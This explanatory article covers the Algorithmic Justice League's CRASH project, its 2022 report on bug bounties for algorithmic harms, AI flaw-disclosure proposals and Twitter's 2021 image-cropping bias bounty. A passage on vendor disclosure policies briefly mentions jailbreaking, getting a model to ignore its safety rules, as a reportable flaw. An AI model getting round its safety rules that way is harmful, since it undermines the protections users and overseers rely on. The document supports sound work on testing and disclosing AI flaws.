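# The Algorithmic Justice League's CRASH project: bug bounties and community reporting for algorithmic harms

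## How the CRASH project began and what it set out to do

The Community Reporting of Algorithmic System Harms (CRASH) project was a research effort by the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), a US non-profit that campaigns against bias in automated systems. It ran from about 2020 to 2022. The initial idea came from computer security, where companies pay outsiders who find and report security flaws in their software. AJL wanted to know whether a similar arrangement could help people find and report harm caused by algorithms, and whether the people harmed could get a remedy.

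An algorithmic harm is injury or unfair treatment of people that results from the design or use of an automated system. According to *Algorithmic Justice League*, the MIT Media Lab's page on the organisation, such systems help determine who gets a job or a loan and how long someone spends in prison, and many people don't know this. Redress is a remedy for the person harmed, such as a reversed decision or compensation. A company can fix its software without providing redress to the people it harmed.

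Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist, founded AJL in 2016 while she was a graduate student at the Media Lab. Face detection software she was working with could not detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. According to the Rockefeller Foundation, which later funded CRASH, her studies from 2018 and 2019 showed that systems from Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and others classified the faces of darker-skinned women less accurately than those of white men. Some of the software misclassified Black women 35 per cent of the time and white men 1 per cent of the time. By June 2020, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft had all announced that they would stop or pause their facial recognition products for law enforcement.

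### How a security bug bounty works

A bug bounty programme is a standing offer by an organisation to reward outsiders who report security flaws in its products. Suppose an online shop has a flaw that lets any customer read another customer's invoices by changing one digit in the web address. Programmes differ in the details, but the usual course of events is this:

1. The shop sets the scope. It publishes a list of the sites and apps that outsiders may test, the kinds of flaw it will pay for and the rules of conduct (no copying of customer data, say). It often promises not to take legal action against anyone who keeps to the rules.
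2. A researcher finds the invoice flaw and sends in a report, which explains where the flaw is, how to reproduce it and what a thief could do with it.
3. Someone triages the report. That person repeats the researcher's steps to see whether the flaw is real, throws out duplicates and anything outside the scope, and grades the severity of what is left.
4. The shop's engineers fix the code.
5. The shop pays the researcher. The sum rises with severity, and as a rule only the first person to report a flaw gets anything. Some programmes pay as soon as triage confirms the flaw, before the fix.
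6. After an agreed period the researcher may publish an account of the flaw, though some programmes never allow it.

Platforms such as HackerOne handle much of this for their clients by hosting the rules, receiving reports, passing on payments and often supplying the people who do the triage. Vulnerability disclosure is the broader term for reporting a flaw to the people who can fix it and, in some cases, to the public. Many organisations accept these reports without paying for them.

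*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) recounts how software vendors and outside researchers began as antagonists. Bounties let researchers do their work and earn money from it, while companies got the findings and some time to act on them before the public heard. AI in 2021, as the paper describes it, looks much like software security before bounties. Much of what anyone knew about harms from AI came from academics and investigative journalists, who had limited access to the systems and often met with hostility from developers. This is a reasonable argument for trying bounties on algorithms, but it considers only researchers and companies and leaves out the people harmed.

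### From Bellagio to CRASH

Buolamwini met Camille François at the Rockefeller Foundation's Bellagio Center in Italy, where the foundation brings together people from different fields. François worked on technology and human rights, and her jobs included doing research at Google and leading a team against disinformation at the firm Graphika. In an account published by the foundation, François said the two were talking about their work in the library when the idea "emerged naturally" for a platform that would apply bug bounties and similar security models to algorithmic harms.

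AJL first called CRASH the Algorithmic Vulnerability Bounty Project. The Rockefeller Foundation's tax return for 2020, *2020 990 PF* (2021), lists a grant paid that year under that name, which is the firmest evidence that the project began in 2020. The money went to the New Venture Fund, a Washington charity, for AJL's bounty project. The return lists amounts and purposes in separate schedules, and the New Venture Fund received several grants that year, so the size of this one is unclear. The Ford Foundation's grant record *New Venture Fund* shows $78,670 for AJL through the same charity, approved in August 2020, but that was core support for research and science communication, with no stated link to CRASH.

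Even under its first name, the project was planned as something broader than a bounty program. The Rockefeller Foundation said its grant was for a "participatory platform" where individuals, companies and others could identify, voice and address algorithmic harms. By March 2021, AJL had replaced "bounty" in the project's name with "community reporting", although the web address still used the old initials.

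Others were considering ideas similar to Buolamwini and François's. In April 2020, Miles Brundage and 58 co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report on how AI developers could back their promises with evidence that others can check. Among other things, it proposed bias and safety bounties, which would pay outsiders for finding bias or dangerous behaviour in AI systems already released. Avin and colleagues, who condensed and updated the report for the journal *Science*, named CRASH as a project exploring the same idea. There is no indication in their paper or François's recollection that one proposal came from the other. Avin and colleagues also cautioned that bounties should not shift the burden away from developers, who should put more into finding problems before release.

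According to the Algorithmic Justice League, the CRASH team had eight members. Buolamwini, François and Sasha Costanza-Chock, a designer and scholar, led it. Deborah Raji was the research fellow for algorithmic harms and Josh Kenway the research fellow for bug bounties. Eshe Shukura led community organising, a role that security programmes don't generally need. Dana Tzegaegbe ran operations, and Julia Rhodes Davis was senior adviser and "experiential lead".

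Costanza-Chock, who is transgender and nonbinary, gives an example at the start of their book *Design Justice* (2020), which opens with a trip through airport security. To start the body scanner, the officer must press a blue "boy" button or a pink "girl" button. The machine often flags people whose bodies don't match the choice, and staff then search them more invasively by hand. Black people's hair, Muslim women's headwraps and disabled people's bodies often set it off too. A security researcher could examine the scanner and find no bug, because the harm comes from a design that assumes two kinds of body and from the procedure staff follow when the alarm goes off.

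### Four aims, one of them about bounties

The Algorithmic Justice League set four aims for CRASH: to prevent harms, report them, redress them and build a community. It mentions bug bounties as a method only under prevention.

Prevention was about how companies might build fairer and more accountable systems. The team planned to look into the feasibility of bug bounties and of "coordinated bias disclosure", which was modelled on the security practice in which the person who finds a flaw and the product's maker agree on when to make it public. The plans also included education and intersectional audits, which check how a system treats people who belong to several groups at once. Buolamwini's face studies did this when they looked at darker-skinned women as well as at skin colour and sex separately.

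AJL gave two examples of harms that people might want to report. In one, a school fires a teacher after an automated assessment tool gives them a low rating. In the other, police arrest a Black man at his home after software wrongly matches his face to security camera footage. AJL asked how people in these situations could report what had happened, know whether algorithmic bias was the cause, and prove it.

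A bounty programme has no ready answer to these hard questions. The person who reports a security flaw is usually an expert who went looking for it and can repeat the attack for the company. The teacher wasn't looking for a flaw and has only one low rating and a dismissal, probably no access to the tool, and no way to run it again on a different teacher to see what changes. Whoever triages the report would have little to reproduce. A pattern might show up if two hundred teachers reported their ratings to the same place, which is an argument for collecting reports from the public, with or without a reward.

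The examples under redress include a Latinx trans woman held in prison before her trial because a biased risk assessment tool gave her a risky score, and a tenant who can't get into their own home because the facial recognition software on the door performs poorly on Black faces. AJL asked how to route each report to the right person, who might be a journalist, a lawyer, a community organiser or a public interest technologist (someone who uses technical skills for the public good). That list doesn't include the software's maker, who receives every report in a bounty programme. A bounty would pay whoever exposed the risk tool and might lead the vendor to correct it, but the woman would stay in prison until someone took her case back to a judge.

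AJL already had some experience of supporting a community campaign. The landlord of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a rent-stabilised housing complex in Brooklyn, wanted to replace key fobs with facial recognition. Tenants objected that the technology often harms people of color, citing the error rates Buolamwini had found, and that they did not want anyone tracking them or their guests. Buolamwini drew attention to their case when she testified before Congress in May 2019. According to the Rockefeller Foundation, the landlord dropped the plan six months later. The research helped by giving evidence to tenants who had already organised. This account includes no technical report to the vendor, and a more accurate system would not have resolved the tenants' objection to being tracked.

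The fourth aim was to build a community by recruiting "AJL Agents" and community partners, who would learn from people harmed by algorithms and from the successes and failures of existing bounty programmes. AJL had taught the public before, including at a Boston Public Library workshop called "Drag Versus AI", where participants learned about face surveillance and how to defeat it by dressing in drag.

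AJL's commitments varied by aim. For prevention and reporting, it said it would "explore" mechanisms and tools. For redress, the hardest problem, it made its strongest commitment, saying it would prototype and iterate systems to ensure that people who experience harm "have some recourse". Evan Tachovsky, then a director at AJL's funder, the Rockefeller Foundation, went further and said that CRASH gives people "a new way to report and seek redress for those harms", although the same article describes AJL as still setting the project up.

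### The public record, 2021 and 2022

The team took the idea to the Mozilla Festival, which ran from 8 to 19 March 2021. In a conversation session called *Hunting Biased Algorithms*, Raji and François (2021) asked whether bias bounties could become as mainstream as bug bounties. A bias bounty is a bounty or contest that rewards reports of bias or other social harm in an algorithmic system.

Raji's answer was guarded, as the trade news site Biometric Update reported it in *Use bug bounty to tackle biometric algorithm bias*. She saw parallels between security flaws and bias, and thought the tools used to find security bugs could help. But the researchers first had to define algorithmic harm, and then someone would need a method for detecting it. It was also unclear why a company would take part. A firm that ignores a security hole puts its own customers at risk, but the people harmed by a biased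 face recognition system are typically not the ones paying for it. Companies might invest in ethical technology voluntarily, but Raji thought cooperation was "only going to happen through regulation or extreme public pressure". If she was right, companies are least likely to offer voluntary bounties where people most need them.

The other dated events of the project's public life are few:

- In July 2021 Twitter offered bounties to researchers who could identify bias in its image-cropping algorithm, as Avin and colleagues noted that December. The contest gave the CRASH researchers a live case to study.
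- In January 2022 AJL published *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?* by Kenway, François, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini. Smith (2022), in *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms*, an article for the site AIhub, gives the full citation, and the Social Science Research Council's *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms* (2022) announced it to readers on 27 January. The interviewees, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms*, its summary page, included the chief executive and the chief technology officer of HackerOne and the security researchers who ran Hack the Pentagon, the US Defense Department's bounty programme.
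- On 2 February 2022 François and Costanza-Chock (2022), in *Neither Band-Aids nor Silver Bullets*, presented the conclusions to a conference of USENIX, an association for computing professionals.
- On 21 June 2022 AJL's paper on algorithmic auditors, "Who Audits the Auditors?", had its presentation at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. The Algorithmic Justice League includes it in the same list of research as the bounty report but does not describe it there as a product of CRASH.

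How the project ended is unclear. François still appeared as co-lead in the programme for the February 2022 talk, so CRASH continued for at least a few days after its main report was published. The end date of 2022 is inferred from the last of these publications. The Algorithmic Justice League was still asking visitors to sign up on a version of the project page with a 2025 copyright line, which listed the same eight names and had no closing notice. The page still describes the reporting tools and the systems for redress in the future tense, and it names no prototype of either.

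## The 2022 report: lessons from security bug bounties

In *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?*, Kenway and colleagues asked how bug bounties might work outside security, and under what conditions they would suit algorithmic harm. They interviewed people who run bounties, read the literature and compared past and present ways of disclosing security flaws. According to Smith, they wanted to know whether bounties could build a community of researchers, encourage the methods and resources a young field needs, and make the industry more open and accountable.

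The interviewees whom the Algorithmic Justice League names in its summary come from security and know how bounties work in practice, though two of them are from HackerOne, which earns its money from bounties. Interviews like these can show what goes wrong in a security programme, but not whether a programme for algorithmic harm would work, and in 2021 Twitter's contest was the only example to study. It therefore makes sense to read the report's five findings as design advice.

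### Bounties had already spread beyond security

The first finding was that a few organisations had begun to use bounties for socio-technical problems, meaning problems that arise from how a technology and its social setting interact, not from code alone. Facebook and Google offered rewards for reports of data abuse, such as an app collecting people's data and passing it on against the platform's rules. In such a case, the platform's own code might be working perfectly, and the problem is what another company does with the data.

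Rockstar Games, the maker of Grand Theft Auto, ran a fairly conventional bounty on HackerOne. Its policy there sets a minimum reward of $150 and leaves the final sum to the company's discretion. Evans (2019), in *Rockstar Games launches new HackerOne program*, noted that minor bugs and reports of cheaters didn't qualify, and that Rockstar said it had not yet found evidence of wrongly banning anyone from Grand Theft Auto Online. But the company also offered a reward for proof of a wrongful ban, which AJL counts as a bounty on systematic errors in cheat-flagging algorithms. Apart from Twitter's bounty, this precedent comes closest to algorithmic harm, because it involves people contesting automated judgements against them. It also requires players to prove that they didn't cheat.

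The last precedent comes from Corellium, a firm that makes virtual phones for security testing. It sponsored work to find mobile software whose privacy protections fell short of the vendors' claims. The sponsor could be a different company from the one being tested, which is unusual for a bounty.

AJL concluded that this spread had no clear structure and had produced no best practices, but would probably accelerate. Its recommendation was a set of "design levers", the choices that shape a disclosure programme. Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, reprint all seven:

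| Lever | Possible settings |
|---|---|
| Target entities | Voluntary (only organisations that agreed to receive reports) or adversarial (other organisations too) |
| Compensation | Non-monetary benefits, a bounty for each finding, a temporary contract that pays regardless of findings, or a salaried job |
| Disclosure | Delayed full disclosure (the researcher may publish after a set time without approval), coordinated disclosure (researcher and organisation agree on publication) or non-disclosure |
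| Participation | Open to the public or by invitation |
| Management | By a bounty platform, by the organisation itself, or a mixture |
| Duration | Ongoing or time-limited |
| Scope and access | From a narrow list of flaws and systems to everything; from "closed box" (public material only) to "open box" (extra technical or organisational access) |

The levers are useful because people often use "bug bounty" for very different programmes. One might invite ten researchers, show them the source code and forbid them to publish, while another may let anybody test any company's product and publish after 90 days.

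Some settings also conflict. A company that has agreed to a programme can open its code to researchers, but others are unlikely to. Anyone investigating an unwilling company will therefore usually have to settle for closed-box testing, which makes bias harder to prove.

### A bounty needs an organisation that can act on reports

In security, bug bounties are one tool among many. Companies with mature security teams follow a "secure development lifecycle", looking for flaws at each stage from the first design to maintenance after release. The second finding of the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) was that organisations need to look for algorithmic harms at each stage too. They also need what AJL calls "digestive systems" to prioritise, assess and act on reports, because a company might otherwise receive many reports of bias and have nobody responsible for deciding which ones matter.

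Acting on reports is also harder for algorithmic harms than for security bugs. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that many software vulnerabilities have clear remedies, while a flaw in a machine learning model may require the vendor to retrain the model, change its architecture or redefine its purpose. Those decisions are expensive, and the person who reads incoming bug reports generally can't make them. This seems to me a stronger reason for AJL's advice than the analogy with security alone.

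### Training, pay and insecure work

The third finding concerned bug hunters, who get lessons and tools from bounty platforms and write guides for one another. AJL wanted similar resources for people who look for algorithmic harms, and warned against building a community that overvalues technical skill and shuts out community advocates.

There is some evidence that training matters to bounty hunters. In a 2023 report on bounties for AI safety, the research organisation Rethink Priorities noted that HackerOne's surveys repeatedly found learning new skills to be a bigger motive than money. Fewer than 1 per cent of HackerOne accounts had ever earned a cash prize, although the top 22 hackers had each made more than $1 million.

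The Algorithmic Justice League's fourth finding was that a few platforms dominate the bug bounty market, their contributors lack diversity, and pay ranges "from nothing to uncertain to incomplete". *Bounty Everything*, a study by Ellis and Stevens for the research institute Data & Society, drew on more than 40 interviews with bounty workers and security experts. It treats hackers as gig workers who carry the risks of the job. A hacker can spend a week on a flaw and earn nothing because someone else reported it the day before. Ellis and Stevens warned that badly designed programmes can use "a global pool of insecure workers" to support companies that release unfinished software quickly and let outsiders find the bugs.

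AJL recommended serious efforts to recruit and retain diverse researchers and community advocates, and to pay them fairly. Bounties are a poor way to do this because they pay only for findings. Someone who has just lost a job or a home may know a great deal about how a system fails, but can hardly afford weeks of work that may go unpaid. A contract that pays regardless of findings would suit them better, although someone would have to choose who gets the contracts.

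### Who may test and who may publish

The fifth finding was that the security field still lacks a good way to support researchers who investigate a company without its consent. Bug bounty platforms act as intermediaries between hackers and companies, but the companies are their customers. Kenway and colleagues acknowledged that platforms can mediate disputes and handle logistics, as Kucenko and colleagues note, but saw a risk that platforms would suppress findings to protect those customers. Companies typically have the right to keep a report secret.

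Jonathan Leitschuh's experience with the video-calling company Zoom is one example. According to a press article excerpted on the site dotat.at, he found a flaw that affected millions of Mac users, and Zoom offered him a bounty through the platform Bugcrowd on condition that he sign a non-disclosure agreement. He turned down the money, gave Zoom the customary 90 days to release a patch, and published the flaw when the company failed to do so. Zoom fixed it after the bad press, so in this one case publicity led to a fix when the private offer had not.

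People who test for bias also face legal risks. In *The Algorithmic Bug Bounty*, Elazari (2018) quoted Facebook's terms of service, which barred users from collecting data by automated means without permission, giving false personal information or opening more than one account. A standard test for discrimination is to create two profiles that differ only in, say, sex, and compare what each one is shown. Creating those profiles would break Facebook's terms. Elazari called for legal safe harbours, which are promises not to take legal action against people who test in good faith.

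*What Public Interest AI Auditors Can Learn from Security Testing* (Brookman, 2023) described a similar problem with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. Courts had recently cleared up much of the uncertainty for security testers, but people testing algorithms still faced barriers. Brookman suggested that they follow security researchers in seeking narrow exemptions from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking digital locks.

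AJL recommended protecting adversarial research and, in Smith's account, guaranteeing "some form of public disclosure". Without that guarantee, a bounty can reduce disclosure. Rethink Priorities gives the example of OpenAI's 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest, which drew 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits. By mid-2023 OpenAI had not released the entries, some of which people might otherwise have posted online.

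### A dismissed teacher files a bug report

AJL gives the example of a teacher who loses their job after a low automated rating. In a hypothetical version of this case, a school district rates 20,000 teachers with a vendor's software. The vendor runs a bounty for reports of bias, and the teacher submits one.

The first problem is that the teacher has no login and the district holds the data behind the rating, so the teacher can send only the rating and an explanation of why it seems wrong.

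Then the vendor's triager has to decide whether there is a flaw. Suppose the vendor openly accepts that 2 per cent of ratings, or 400 teachers' ratings, will be badly wrong. The triager then closes the report, because the vendor already expects some bad ratings. Cattell and colleagues explain that everyone expects machine learning systems to make mistakes, so a report usually has to show a statistical pattern before it counts as an issue. To show one, the teacher would need many colleagues' ratings, broken down by race, age or type of school. If forty colleagues did send in the same complaint, a security programme would normally reject thirty-nine as duplicates, even though the repeated complaints are evidence of a pattern.

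Even if the triager accepts the report, an ordinary security scale would rate the flaw as minor. It exposes no data and gives an attacker nothing to exploit, and the report documents harm to only one person, the teacher, who has lost a salary. For comparison, Rockstar's policy is to pay typically $150 to $500 for a low-severity flaw.

Finally, the vendor retrains the model, and next year's ratings are fairer. The teacher is still out of work, because the district made the decision and the vendor can't reverse it. The repair may even hurt the teacher's case. Cattell and colleagues observe that users often can't see which version of a model they are dealing with, and that nobody can reproduce a problem once the vendor has fixed it. If the programme also requires secrecy, the teacher can't show a lawyer the vendor's confirmation.

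Different settings of AJL's levers would help with some of this. Open-box access would make the bias easier to prove, and a right to publish would let the teacher use the findings at a hearing. But none of the seven levers concerns redress. The compensation lever covers paying the researcher for finding the flaw, while someone who has been harmed needs compensation for that harm or their job back.

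### How people received and used the report

The report's first audience was largely in security and technology policy. The Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies at Columbia University hosted a joint launch of the report and *Bounty Everything*, where Kenway and François appeared alongside Ellis and Stevens. The pairing made sense because *Bounty Everything* described how existing bounties affected the people working on them, and the 2022 report considered extending bounties to new problems.

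At USENIX's Enigma conference, François and Costanza-Chock also asked what security programmes could, in turn, learn from people working on algorithmic harms. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Bug Bounties & Bridge-Building* (2022) lists a further discussion on 26 April with François, Elazari and HackerOne's chief technology officer, Alex Rice. Press coverage included Smith's summary for AIhub, and the MacArthur Foundation publicised its grantee's work in *bug bounties to expose and prevent algorithmic harms*.

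Later researchers mostly drew on the report's design levers. Rethink Priorities named the AJL report as one of its four main sources and considered every lever in it, adding others such as prize size and whether testing happens before or after release. It concluded that organisers should think hardest about the criteria for winning, who manages the programme, how much access hunters get and what becomes public. Its subject was catastrophic risk from powerful AI, whereas the AJL report dealt with harms to people such as tenants and teachers.

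Rethink Priorities was also less optimistic than AJL about growth. It expected safety bounties to do less well than security bounties because AI flaws are harder to fix. It also remarked that bias bounties "haven't snowballed" and that only people who already cared about bias had run them. Kucenko and colleagues found just five bias bounty programmes up to 2024. AJL's prediction that the trend would keep accelerating was wrong for bias bounties, at least over those years.

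### From security bugs to AI flaws

Other researchers have shared AJL's concern with disclosure. In 2024 Cattell and colleagues proposed "coordinated flaw disclosure", which adapts coordinated disclosure from security to machine learning. They define a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of the design. This definition covers bias, which often falls outside the standard definition of a security vulnerability.

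The vendor would start by publishing a detailed model card, a document that describes the system's purpose and known limits. In one sample statement, the vendor promises images "free of demographic bias". A user who finds behaviour that breaks the promise can file a report with even one example. The vendor checks the examples and decides whether they violate the card. If it rejects the report, the user can appeal to an independent panel, which may ask the vendor for data that the user can't see. Accepted examples go into an automated test that runs on later versions, in case the flaw comes back.

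The panel would help with the teacher's problem of proof because it could look at the ratings of all 20,000 teachers. AJL's worry about platforms that depend on their clients is also a good argument for an independent judge. An obvious weakness is that the vendor writes the card and can limit its violations by promising little. Cattell and colleagues try to limit this with a rule that would cover common uses even if the vendor never listed them. Their process still ends with a repair to the model, so the teacher would have to seek reinstatement elsewhere.

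*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly recommends shared infrastructure. Coordination centres would route reports by tag, so that Meta, for instance, could subscribe to reports of flaws in its Llama 3.3 model. Good-faith testers would have safe harbour.

Companies have been slower, and although bounties may have spread beyond security, as AJL observed, they haven't spread very far. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36 per cent had no channel for reports and only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks. Policies most consistently accepted flaws that breached ordinary security goals (91 per cent), compared with harmful output (45 per cent) and jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules (27 per cent). The paper also compared the policies with 320 real incidents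 and found that most incidents involved the safety of content, while vendors concentrated on technical vulnerabilities.

The most practical attempt to fill the gap so far is a reporting form. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Nine allowed public disclosure, which is encouraging given AJL's recommendation, but only three let people report anonymously. The paper found little evidence that AI developers published the reports they received or shared them with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and someone who found a flaw in several companies' models had to fill in several forms.

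The team built FLARE-AI to connect these systems rather than replace them. Its single form has six required fields and can send one report to many recipients. Following Longpre and colleagues' 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, it accepts reports of every kind of flaw, and it asks early on whether the flaw has already caused harm. By June 2026, FLARE-AI had a working demonstration, and several organisations had committed to connecting their systems to it. It is not yet known whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs, and Longpre and colleagues leave that question to future research.

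The dismissed teacher could fill in this form, but the report would go to AI developers, security agencies, flaw databases and coordinators. AJL had also wanted to reach lawyers, journalists and community organisers. The 49 experts who advised on the design came from 32 organisations, including seven AI developers and two bounty platforms but no trade union or tenants' group. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a better form doesn't resolve a researcher's legal liability, and they still describe safe harbour as essential, eight years after Elazari asked for it.

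## Twitter's 2021 bias bounty and the programmes that followed

AJL researchers watched Twitter's 2021 contest to find bias in its image-cropping software, commented on it in the press and later assessed it in a case study for their 2022 report. AJL neither organised nor judged the contest.

### How Twitter cropped photos

From 2018, Twitter used a machine learning model to crop photos to fit the feed. The model predicted saliency, or how strongly each part of a picture draws the eye. According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm*, Twitter trained the model on eye-tracking data, which records where people look in an image.

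Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, describe the steps:

1. The system lays a grid of points over the photo, and the model predicts a saliency score for each point.
2. The system picks the point with the highest score and looks up the shape of preview it needs.
3. If the left and right halves of the photo have nearly the same scores, it crops around the centre.
4. Otherwise it trims either the height or the width, keeping the top-scoring point inside the preview.

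This method can turn a tiny difference in scores into a large difference in who is shown. If a tall photo has a face scoring 0.81 at the top and another scoring 0.80 at the bottom, the preview may show only the first. If the model scores one group's faces slightly higher on average, that group will appear in far more than its share of previews.

In September 2020 a PhD student, Colin Madland, posted that Twitter's image crop favoured his face over that of a Black colleague. Over the weekend many other users ran their own tests. In one well-known test, the preview showed the white senator Mitch McConnell and left out Barack Obama. Yee and colleagues point out that single examples can't establish a pattern, and that even one user's 92 trials with a research collection of faces were a small sample.

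Twitter's own study joined photos of celebrities into random pairs. If the model treated two groups equally, it would choose each group half the time. Behr, a writer for the technology site DIGIT, reports a 4 per cent bias towards white people over Black people and an 8 per cent bias towards women over men. The Community Voice, which reprinted Twitter's figures, also lists a 2 per cent difference in favour of white men over Black men.

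Users had also complained that crops showed women's bodies instead of their faces. Twitter checked 100 images per group and found that about three in 100 crops missed the head, usually to show something like the number on a sports shirt. But Birhane, Prabhu and Whaley (2022), in *Auditing Saliency Cropping Algorithms*, tested full-body photos of women in front of logo-covered backdrops and found that crops showed the women's bodies instead of their faces worryingly often. The choice of photos evidently affected the results, which is a good reason to let outsiders choose some of them.

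In May 2021 Twitter began showing ordinary photos uncropped in its phone apps. The company had concluded that how to crop a picture is "a decision best made by people". It still used its cropping model on some images elsewhere on the service.

### The contest

Yee thought Twitter's study was too narrow, partly because it reduced race to Black and white. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the company's machine learning ethics team, saw a bias bounty as a way to get more help. Chowdhury had thought of the idea three years earlier at DEF CON, a large hacking conference, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes*. In Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, Chowdhury said that companies often deal only with the loudest complaints, because many of the people affected have no contacts at the platform.

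Twitter's team had about four weeks to prepare. Some colleagues worried about trade secrets, but it helped that the cropping code was already public. Twitter (2021) shared the model and code again in its announcement and invited anyone with a HackerOne account to submit an assessment between 30 July and 6 August. HackerOne hosted the contest and paid the prizes.

The four judges were Ariel Herbert-Voss of OpenAI, Matt Mitchell of the Ford Foundation, Patrick Hall of the law firm Bnh.ai, and Peiter "Mudge" Zatko, Twitter's head of security. First prize was $3,500, second $1,000 and third $500. The most innovative and the most generalisable entries each received $1,000, bringing the total to $7,000. Around 32 entries came in, most of them in the last few hours, and the team had less than 48 hours to grade them.

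The programme was quite open by the standards of AJL's design levers. Participants could publish their findings, and Kucenko and colleagues class the access as open-box. They also summarise the researcher Paola Lopez's objection that participants could submit images and get back scores and crops, but had no meaningful view of the model's inner workings. That was enough to find a bias, as the entries showed, but it made the causes harder to establish.

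### What the entrants found

Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student at the Swiss university EPFL, won first prize. Comparing photos of two different people is a poor test of the model because the lighting, pose and background differ as well as the faces. Kulynych avoided much of this problem by using a computer vision model to generate realistic faces with different physical features, then comparing the scores Twitter's model gave them. Twitter called this a "counterfactual approach", a way to test how the score would change if the person in the picture looked younger, say, or had lighter skin.

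The model favoured faces that looked slim and young, with light or warm-coloured, smooth skin and stereotypically feminine features, according to The Next Web's *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021). The entry used generated faces rather than photos that users had posted, so it couldn't show how often the bias had affected real previews. Kulynych said that it had "plenty of limitations" and that a week was too short for rigour. He still thought the speed was an advantage, because a company could learn of a likely harm years before anyone had proved it.

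The company HALT AI came second. It found that in group photos the model almost never picked a person with white hair as the most salient, and that it sometimes cropped out people in wheelchairs. Roya Pakzad, in third place, showed that the model favoured English over Arabic text in memes. The prize for innovation went to Vincenzo di Cicco, who found that the model favoured emoji with lighter skin. The most generalisable entry, from an anonymous participant, showed that adding padding around an image could bypass the cropping.

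Some entries outside the top five were also careful. In *Language bias in an image cropping algorithm*, the GitHub user mattjdavis compared words in 12 languages and found a strong preference for the Latin alphabet. Longer words might have explained this, so mattjdavis repeated the test with nonsense words of equal width. The preference remained, which supports Pakzad's finding.

In *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, Verő used photos of homes and possessions from around the world, labelled by household income. The model tended to favour poorer families' rooms and richer families' belongings. Verő suspected that it favoured the rooms because of their clutter and the belongings because of their shine and logos.

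### How the scoring worked

Twitter had to score harm numerically, which security bounties rarely do in this form. Yee told Tech Brew that a hacker either can or can't break into a system, while people disagree about what is harmful or fair. Twitter asked entrants to propose a score for their own entries, and the self-assessments by mattjdavis and Verő show how they understood the rubric.

An entry first earned base points for the type of harm. For unintentional harms, which come from ordinary photos, stereotyping and under-representation were worth 20 points each, erasure 15 and damage to reputation 8. Harms that someone causes deliberately with a doctored image earned fewer points.

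Entrants then multiplied the base points by the sum of several multipliers, which covered damage, the number of users affected, likelihood, the justification for calling something a harm, and the clarity of the evidence. For deliberate harms, ease of exploitation replaced likelihood. Creativity could earn extra credit.

Verő gave the class-bias entry 63 base points and multipliers totalling 6.3, for a score of 396.9. mattjdavis gave the language entry 15 base points for erasure and multipliers totalling 6.2, for a score of 93. Verő's score was more than four times as high mainly because it counted the same bias as four types of harm, while mattjdavis counted one type at a time. Outsiders can't tell which method the judges would have accepted, because Twitter didn't publish scores even for the winners.

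### AJL's assessment

Sasha Costanza-Chock, then AJL's director of research and design, told Tech Brew that Twitter had been "very thoughtful about the criteria". Costanza-Chock liked that entrants could earn points for explaining why a bias would harm a community in its social setting and for looking at more than one marginalised group, both of which a purely technical scoring system might have ignored.

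The main criticism was that the scoring gave points for the number of people affected. Small groups sometimes suffer the worst harm, and Costanza-Chock warned that this would give researchers less reason to look for problems affecting trans people.

Two invented entries illustrate the scoring. One shows that the model tends to crop out people who wear glasses. The other shows that when trans people post a picture from before their transition beside a recent one, the preview tends to pick the old picture. Both get 20 base points for under-representation and the same marks for damage (1.2), likelihood (1.3), justification (1.25) and clarity (1.25). For affected users, the glasses entry gets 1.3, the figure Verő used for a harm that can reach everyone, and the trans entry gets an assumed 1.0.

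- Glasses: 20 × (1.2 + 1.3 + 1.3 + 1.25 + 1.25) = 126 points
- Old photos: 20 × (1.2 + 1.0 + 1.3 + 1.25 + 1.25) = 120 points

The more hurtful problem therefore scores lower, but only by about 5 per cent, because the multipliers are added together. The gap would grow if the judges also rated that problem as less likely, and would close if they gave it enough extra credit for severity. AJL was right about the direction of the incentive, but on these numbers it looks fairly weak, and HALT AI won second prize with findings that included wheelchair users. The incentive may matter more before anyone enters, when a researcher with one week to spare is choosing a subject and photos of a small group are hard to find.

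The judges and staff seem to have noticed some of the rubric's limits themselves. They created an honourable mention category on the spot for entries that hadn't scored well but contained important findings.

In its case study, which Kucenko and colleagues summarise, AJL saw "potentially wide-reaching value" in the contest but had several other complaints. Twitter gave no reward or recognition to the people who first raised the problem. It didn't define its terms clearly or properly justify the weights, and it withheld the scores, which made the rubric harder for others to use. AJL also argued that Twitter had taken little risk, because the public already knew about the bias, the code was open, and the company had partly retired the model.

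### When the harm is in the design

Kulynych's more basic objection to bounties was that many algorithmic harms come from design choices rather than mistakes, so there may be no bug that the company wants to fix. His example was an algorithm that spreads clickbait to keep people engaged. A researcher could document the damage, and the company could reply that the system was working as planned. Kulynych also objected to labelling every social and ethical concern about algorithms as "bias".

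Twitter withdrew its cropping model partly because even a cropper with perfectly equal scores would have taken a choice away from the person posting the photo. Twitter made the important decision, whether to use the model at all, before the contest began. A spokesperson later said that the contest's goal "was not to identify additional changes we need to make to our product", according to Hi-Network's *Twitter algorithmic bias bounty challenge unveils age language and skin tone issues*, though Twitter did say that the lessons would inform its later work.

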